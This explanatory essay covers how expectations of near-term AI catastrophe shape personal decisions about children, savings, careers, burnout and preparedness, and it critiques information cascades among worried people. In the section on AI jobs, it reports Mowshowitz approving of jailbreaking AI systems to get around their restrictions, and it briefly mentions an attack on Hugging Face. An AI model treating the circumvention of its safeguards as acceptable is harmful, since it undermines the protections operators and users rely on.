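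People can change how much they save every month, and they can usually withdraw the money early. They cannot undo having a child, and the child cannot consent to the risk. These are reasons to be more careful than with money, but not necessarily to wait until the future is clearer, because fertility declines with age and people who wait long enough can no longer have children.

A couple who are both 32 and want a child might wait ten years to see whether AI brings disaster. If a catastrophe comes in the eighth year, they will have avoided some dread but missed perhaps seven years with a child. Wise would consider this a loss, though the reader who wanted children to outlive them would be relieved. If the future is transformed and people survive, the delay may do little harm, because better medicine may let people have children later in life. But waiting could also leave the couple with a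 newborn in the middle of an upheaval. One LessWrong user recommended having children sooner because older children would need less attention at such a time.

If the catastrophe does not come, the couple will be 42 and may be unable to conceive, or have time for only one child when they wanted three. They may also still not know whether it is coming, because the danger can look ten years away in each of the ten years they wait. One participant in *Would you have a baby in 2024* had advised people in 2012 to hold off on having children until humanity had a better idea of what it could hope for. More than a decade later, this person still thought people should not create new lives, and now expected superintelligence within five years.

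A short delay is easier to defend. Another participant pointed out that some people see the first few years of parenthood as a chore, with the rewards coming later. If the first two years are as bad for the parents as the next two are good, the good years don't make up for the bad ones until the child is four, so someone who expects disaster before then has a reason not to have a child. The expectant parent at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute agreed that people who think disaster may be two years away might not want to spend that time pregnant or with an infant. A mother in the same 2024 discussion, who was expecting her second child, had once reasoned this way too. But a month after her first was born, she suddenly felt that it would have been worth it even if the world ended the next day.

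A couple in their mid-twenties can wait two or three years to see whether the shortest forecasts come true, with little effect on their chances of having children. A couple in their late thirties who wait that long may no longer be able to conceive. The 34-year-old who had decided to save less was in a similar position. His partner was older than him and they would not be ready for another three years, so he thought they had become less likely to have biological children and more likely to adopt.

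### Who is putting it off

One parent wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that plans for a second child had been on hold indefinitely since 2020, when their AI timelines shortened sharply. Both spouses really wanted another child and could have had one by then. The writer appears to be Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and the lead author of *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo wrote under his own name on LessWrong that he did not have a second child because his estimate of the chance of AGI by 2040 had risen from 30% to more than 70%. He thought much depended on whether a person was working to reduce the risk and whether a child would substantially get in the way, and he thought both applied to him.

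His reason therefore falls under the exception Mowshowitz allows, and it gives little support to someone with short timelines and an unrelated job. Kokotajlo has not become much more optimistic since. In July he told The Diary Of CEO (*OpenAI Whistleblower FINALLY Speaks*, 2026) that there is a 70% chance of AI causing human extinction and that superintelligence could arrive before the end of the decade.

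Good evidence on how many people are making such choices is hard to find. International Business Times' *Over 7 in 10 American Gen Zs Say It's A Bad Time* (2026) describes widespread gloom about having children in an October survey. Park's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports growing concern about AI in the same generation, largely over jobs. But the concern about AI may not be causing the gloom about having children.

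Research on why people have fewer children points mostly to causes other than AI. Cohen (2026), in *Most Americans who aren't having children don't want to*, reexamined a 2024 survey of childless adults and found that personal preference was their main reason. In a survey of nearly 8,000 American adults, Kearney, Wilson and Barson (2026), in *Marriage, Children, and Life Priorities*, found that unmarried, childless people aged 25 to 34 thought a good relationship, a fulfilling career, ample money and owning a home would each add much more to their satisfaction than children. Space Daily's *A UN survey of 14,000 adults suggests people aren't simply choosing smaller* (2026) reports that one in five adults expect to have fewer children than they want, and lists cost, insecure work and fear of the future as the main obstacles. If AI is already affecting births, it may be doing so more through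 insecure work than through fear of extinction.

### Children and work on the danger

Mowshowitz's claim that children take little away from creative work is open to question for people who work on AI risk. In *Kids and Time*, Jeff Kaufman counted his monthly blog posts and found that his first child hardly reduced his writing. He had twelve weeks of leave and could do much of his socialising with a baby on his lap. His free time disappeared when the family also bought a house that needed a lot of work. In *My thoughts on parenting and having an impactful career*, a parent describes working only somewhat less hard than they would without a child, and considers the lost time a small reason not to take more senior roles.

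Wise is more sceptical. She doubts the theories that parenthood makes people more productive, especially mothers. She thinks people may reasonably put either family or work first, and suggests spending a lot on childcare as a compromise. But she thinks it would be corrosive for a field to treat not having children as a sign of dedication.

Anna Salamon, a co-founder of the Center for Applied Rationality, and Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, took opposite sides in an online discussion, *Anna and Oliver discuss Children and X-Risk*. Habryka argued that reducing existential risk requires ambitious plans on a world scale, and that people tend to stop attempting ambitious things once they have children. He added that they also lose the flexibility to try risky experiments. Salamon argued that much apparent work on AI risk is driven by something else, such as a wish to avoid feeling afraid or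 to feel important, and that work done out of real concern achieves far more. She suspected that the desire for children is very basic in most people, and that those who act in line with it have a better chance of doing real work.

Neither had offered data, so other participants looked for some. One listed eight prominent people with children, including Elon Musk, Bill Gates and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Another pointed out that only about 7% of people are childless by choice, so such lists prove little. If choosing not to have children doubled a person's chance of great success, about 13% of the most successful people would be childless by choice, and a random list of eight of them would still include nobody who was childless by choice about a third of the time.

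Another participant in *Anna and Oliver discuss Children and X-Risk* cited a study in which unmarried childless women had about 33% more wealth than unmarried mothers, while childless married couples had only about 5% more than married parents. Wealth is a poor measure of useful work, and people who choose to have children differ from those who don't in other ways. The same participant guessed that having children cuts a woman's chance of a major achievement by at least 40%, with a weaker effect for men. The difference between men and women is a fair criticism of the list, since many famous fathers had wives who did most of the childcare.

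### Raising children and telling them

Wise compares parents today with people who were training their children as blacksmiths or shoemakers in 1750, when factories were coming. She adds that it would have been a mistake to stop teaching those trades then, because factories took a long time to replace them. Her children go to school as usual, partly because the pandemic convinced her that they would not be happier at home. But she tries to live a little more as if life might be short, with more hugs and more travel, even when the travel means missing school.

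She discourages much contact with AI for now because she worries that the children could fall in love with it or end up in a strange state of mind. One reader disagreed and described an eight-year-old who loves using ChatGPT as a tutor in maths and English. Another parent wanted to leave their children money and social standing, in case people can no longer rise through their own work.

Mowshowitz says he would not hide the risk from his children, any more than he would hide the risk of nuclear war. But he sees no use in telling children that they may not grow up, or in giving them a special talk about it, because this would only distress them. A reader asked how and when he would tell them, but he does not specify.

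Wise's family mostly waits for the children to ask. One daughter became interested in extinction at about four, after learning what had happened to the dinosaurs. She would check the window for asteroids but didn't seem upset. Wise thinks the children worry more about climate change and pandas losing their habitat, because they hear about those outside the family. In a comment under Mowshowitz's post, she wrote that learning about death had caused some bedtime tears but few other obvious effects, and that losing someone they knew affected the children more. When their eight-year-old asked whether humans would go extinct in her lifetime, Kaufman said definitely not, because humans would not be extinct as long as she was alive, but the girl said that didn't make her feel better.

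## Work, burnout and drastic changes of life

Some people respond to a frightening forecast by changing far more than their savings or family plans. Mowshowitz uses one person as a warning, writing "Don't be like past Cate Hall", but adds that he means only in this particular way and that she is pretty cool in general.

Hall is a former lawyer who now runs the Astera Institute, a private foundation that supports science and technology projects. According to Big Think's profile *Cate Hall*, one index ranked her the world's top female poker player in 2016. Mowshowitz leaves the details of her mistake to her Twitter posts. He writes that the positions in question made little physical sense, that she readily admits this, and that she was speaking against her own interest in order to help others. He thinks anyone in her situation should ask how they became so confident about the future, and whether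 their actions would have made sense even if they had been right.

Hall still sees reason to worry about AI. In Podrocket's interview *How to be Agentic in the Age of AI*, she argues for slowing its development so that society has time to work out how to manage it.

### Beliefs that spread by cascade

Mowshowitz saw some of what happened himself, and he cites another Twitter user, Astrid Wilde, who reported dozens of cases similar to Hall's. He blames a local information cascade, in which people adopt a belief because others around them hold it, and each new believer makes the belief look better supported to the next person.

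Suppose ten friends start with even odds on a claim, and each has private evidence that points the right way 60% of the time. If they all independently conclude that the claim is true, the odds in its favour are 1.5¹⁰ to 1, or about 58 to 1. If nine of them copied the first, the odds are only 1.5 to 1, but an outsider who only counts how many friends agree can't tell the two cases apart.

Mowshowitz asked readers to consider whether this might be happening again, and whether it might have distorted their forecasts as well as their behaviour. Raemon (2018) had already raised this worry in *"Taking AI Risk Seriously"*, which called AGI within ten years plausible and within thirty quite likely, but admitted that a "somewhat embarrassing chunk" of the shorter estimates came from what smart people seemed to think, and that those people might be in a cascade themselves. Eight years later, after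 AI has solved famous open problems in mathematics, the forecast looks reasonable. A belief that spreads through a cascade can still be true, even though people's agreement is then only weak evidence for it.

The same caution applies to the alarm of 2026. By September, a post by Jacob Coxon about an AI apocalypse had passed 100 million views within days, according to Fortune (2026). Jan Leike's nearly identical post on resigning from OpenAI in May 2024 had drawn 6.1 million. Fortune attributes the difference more to reach and the political climate than to the argument. Someone who became frightened because everyone else had should therefore not treat other people's fear as new evidence, though they can treat what AI systems have done, such as July's attack on Hugging Face, as evidence.

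*Consider chilling out in 2028*, written while *AI 2027* was gaining attention, suggests that worried people pause and seriously reconsider their focus on doom if 2028 feels basically like the time of writing. The aim is to avoid getting stuck in a mistaken belief. The author admits to not knowing exactly how to define "basically like", but even a vague test is useful if people agree to it in advance.

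Mowshowitz also warns that satisfying people who ask why you haven't burned your bridges is a really bad reason to burn them. A dramatic sacrifice shows only that someone is sincere, but onlookers may take it as evidence that the belief is well founded, adding to the cascade.

### Jobs and learning to code

Readers asked Mowshowitz when AI would take their jobs, and he answered that nobody could know. In 2023, earlier predictions about which jobs would go first seemed wrong to him, as did predictions of imminent mass unemployment. He told readers to consider AI when they next chose a career, but not to leave their present job yet. He thought learning to use AI well might keep them ahead in the meantime.

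Mowshowitz thought conventional career planning was poor even if AI never mattered much, because people too rarely start businesses, own equity or concentrate on building skills. He encouraged people to start businesses for reasons other than AI, and to consider whether a business that used AI would make the danger from AI worse.

His readers disagreed about which occupations were safe. One suggested therapy, tutoring and childcare, where people want a human being. Another expected AI to be able to replace therapists and tutors within a few years, and thought plumbing, carpet fitting and construction were safer. A young doctor in India, answering *How do AI timelines affect how you live your life* in 2022, was avoiding radiology and surgery, thought psychiatry was safer, and had ruled out any specialist training that would take more than ten years.

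Avoiding long training makes sense under more forecasts than betting on a particular trade does. Suppose a two-year course costs $40,000 a year in fees and lost pay, then raises earnings by $16,000 a year. It breaks even five years after it ends, or seven years after it starts. A three-month course that costs $10,000 and raises earnings by $8,000 a year breaks even fifteen months after it ends. Someone who doubts that any new skill will stay valuable for long should prefer the short course, even though it raises pay by less.

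Mowshowitz's most specific suggestion was to prioritize learning to code over learning other things. He thought coding would help people keep up with events and make practical use of AI. He wrote that if AI wiped out the demand for coding, that would be "the least of your worries".

That last argument is weaker now than when he made it. In October 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude had written more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Mowshowitz's argument works only if machines take over coding at about the time they take over everything else. Instead, they already do most of the coding at a leading AI company, while a newly trained programmer who can't find a job still has to worry about ordinary things like rent.

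But Anthropic's figure does not measure demand for programmers. If AI writes 90% of a company's code and the total grows tenfold, people still write as much as before. Anthropic is also an unusual employer because it makes the tool. Its engineers increasingly direct and review the AI's work instead of writing code line by line.

The other arguments for learning to code still hold, but they are weaker. Anyone can now get a simple program by asking for it in plain English, but someone who understands software can better judge whether the result works and follow what is happening in AI. This is a good reason to spend a few months learning how programs work and how to check them, but not to spend years practising writing them by hand.

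Mowshowitz is harsher about jobs in AI itself. He says that people who enter the field to help end up, by default, working mainly on capabilities, which makes AI more powerful and the situation worse. He considers working directly on capabilities, or funding that work, about as bad as any job can be. He thinks building applications is less bad, but successful ones attract money for more capable models. He approves of attempts to jailbreak AI systems, which means getting around their restrictions, because they do more to help people understand the systems than to advance them. He gives no figures for how often people who join to help end up working on capabilities, so his warning is best treated as a reason to ask what a particular job would involve.

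### Quitting to study AI

Andrew Critch, who founded the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, once gave what sounds like the opposite advice. When Raemon asked him what people looking to donate to AI safety should do, Critch said in effect that those with three years of living expenses saved should quit their jobs and live on the money while they study AI full-time and figure out what to do.

Raemon adds that the savings should cover a comfortable life and the break should last between about six months and two years, so that people can learn what they need before they start worrying about money. The plan suits people who can direct their own study towards a vague goal and are not already doing something comparably important. It requires them to have built up savings, as Mowshowitz recommends.

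Critch's main reason was that, in his view, too few people understood both the technical theory and the politics of organisations, so he couldn't hand over complicated tasks and trust that someone would do them well. He also thought that understanding AI takes long stretches of uninterrupted work, which a day job prevents, so he recommended paying for taxis, food deliveries and assistants to free up time. He advised people to write down their plans and show them to two to four others who think in different ways, which also gives some protection against a cascade.

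The value of this advice depends on how much time remains. If someone has *T* years in which they can help and spends the first one studying, the year is worthwhile only if it makes them more than *T*/(*T* − 1) times as useful. With ten years, the period Critch had in mind in 2018, they need to become 11% more useful. With three years they need to become 50% more useful, and with two, twice as useful. If Jeff Kaufman is right to plan for one to three more productive years, a long period of study is harder to justify than it was in 2018, even though the danger looks closer. Raemon's smaller suggestions, to spend three hours thinking about AI and then perhaps a full weekend, take up little of the remaining time on any forecast.

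### Burnout on a short timeline

Anna Salamon, who defended having children in her discussion with Habryka, is also closer to Mowshowitz on work. People had told her they were putting parts of their lives on hold because AI was an emergency. Salamon (2022) replied in *What should you change in response to an "emergency"?* that the right response depends on how long the emergency will last and how well people know what to do about it.

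Skipping sleep may help someone who has five hours to deal with a problem but will hurt someone who has a year. A homeowner who is certain to lose the house without the next mortgage payment may be right to work long hours at a mind-numbing job. When people don't know what would help, Salamon thinks they should mostly protect their general abilities, since those are more likely to be useful than whatever they would gain by sacrificing them.

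She considered AI an emergency of this poorly understood kind. She would not have been too surprised if the greatest danger came within a couple of years, or after more than thirty. She had seen people burn themselves out on things like random machine-learning internships, and others had told her that they had lost the ability to have serious hobbies because of their work on AI safety or effective altruism. Raemon had once grown steadily more miserable for three years at the thought that the world was burning. These personal observations do not establish how common burnout is or how much useful work it prevents.

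The usual argument against overwork is that it soon leaves people unable to help at all. Raemon made this argument assuming timelines of ten to twenty years, and allowed that unsustainable effort might be warranted at some point. Suppose someone does one and a half times their normal work for 18 months, then collapses and does nothing for a year. If they repeat this cycle for twenty years, they do 216 months' worth of normal work instead of 240. But if only the first two years matter, they do 27 months' worth instead of 24, and overworking reduces their total only if they collapse before month 16.

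So the reply is much weaker for someone who is right that two years will decide everything. But they may be wrong, and then they will collapse while there is still work to do. The calculation also assumes that the extra hours are as useful as the normal ones. Salamon says her conclusion depends more on how little people know about making AI safe than on how soon the danger will come, and she applies it even to a five-year period. A researcher with six weeks to test a model before its release might sensibly work through the weekends, because they have a deadline and a clear task. Someone who feels they must do something after reading an alarming forecast usually doesn't have a deadline or a clear task.

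Emergencies can also be attractive. One reader of Salamon's post realised they were drawn to situations where every move is forced, because these remove uncertainty and responsibility for difficult choices. Salamon thinks AI risk can also do people good by making them drop pointless habits, try new things and see their friends now. She suggests looking at whether someone exercises, keeps a decent home and still takes an interest in things, or lives on stimulants and says they have no time.

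### What people say they changed

In 2023 someone wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that their AI timelines had shortened by about twenty years within a few months. They compared this to a terminal diagnosis, with the same uncertainty, and felt fairly alone with it. They went to counselling, and antidepressants helped. They were still saving for retirement, but they were also spending more on quality of life, throwing more parties and moving their career towards AI.

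The answers to *How do AI timelines affect how you live your life* vary just as much. One participant was leaving particle physics for AI safety, partly so that they and their friends would not die. Another had dropped an extreme plan for early retirement and started writing short stories while human writing might still be worth reading. A third was about 30% more anxious than before but kept a nine-to-five job, partly because it was grounding, and was planning a long-postponed trip to Thailand. This person had also stopped caring much about long-term health, but found that eating too much unhealthy food made them feel worse right away.

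These accounts can't show how common such reactions are, since people who changed nothing have less reason to answer and those worst affected may have stopped reading about AI. They also don't show how the changes turned out over several years.

They are therefore a weak test of Mowshowitz's claim that living only for pleasure soon feels hollow. One participant saw no point in retirement planning and recommended that people "sod around in the sunshine" while they could, but did not say how long this had stayed enjoyable. The former early-retirement enthusiast had taken time off during the pandemic and found that not working didn't suit them, which slightly supports the claim. Some of the happiest reports involve no sacrifice of the future. One person asked out their crushes, which worked out well, and another got back together with a partner of about ten years.

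### Preparing for disruption

When asked whether people should prepare for AI by doing things like stocking up on canned goods, Mowshowitz said the only preparations called for were ones people should have made anyway. He recommended keeping one's circumstances flexible and being mentally ready for radical change. He also pointed out that war, economic depression or hyperinflation could upset people's plans even without AI, which makes ordinary emergency supplies easier to justify.

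Some people have done much more. One described keeping passports current in case the family had to leave the country, and building friendships they could rely on in an emergency. They also listed a rural home near relatives, with stored food and fuel, a wood stove, a generator and solar panels.

The passports and friendships fit Mowshowitz's advice because they require little and are useful in a normal future. A house bought mainly as a refuge is a much larger bet. It helps most if a disruption is bad enough to cut off supplies to cities but mild enough for a well-stocked family to survive. If the chance of that is 5%, a $1,000 store of food, water and medicine is worth buying if it would be worth at least $20,000 to the household then. A $200,000 refuge would have to be worth $4 million, or less if its owners also benefit from living there or selling it.

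The Indian doctor saw no point in trying to escape a hostile superintelligence: "You can't hide, and if you run, you'll just die tired." But the doctor was planning to emigrate, because automation might destroy the value of India's cheap labour and leave the country unable to support people who had lost their jobs. Emigrating is a drastic change, but citizenship of a richer country, unlike a shelter, would be useful even if AI progress stalled. The doctor hoped to become a citizen within seven years, while other countries were still willing to accept new citizens, and then to give the rest of the family somewhere to go.
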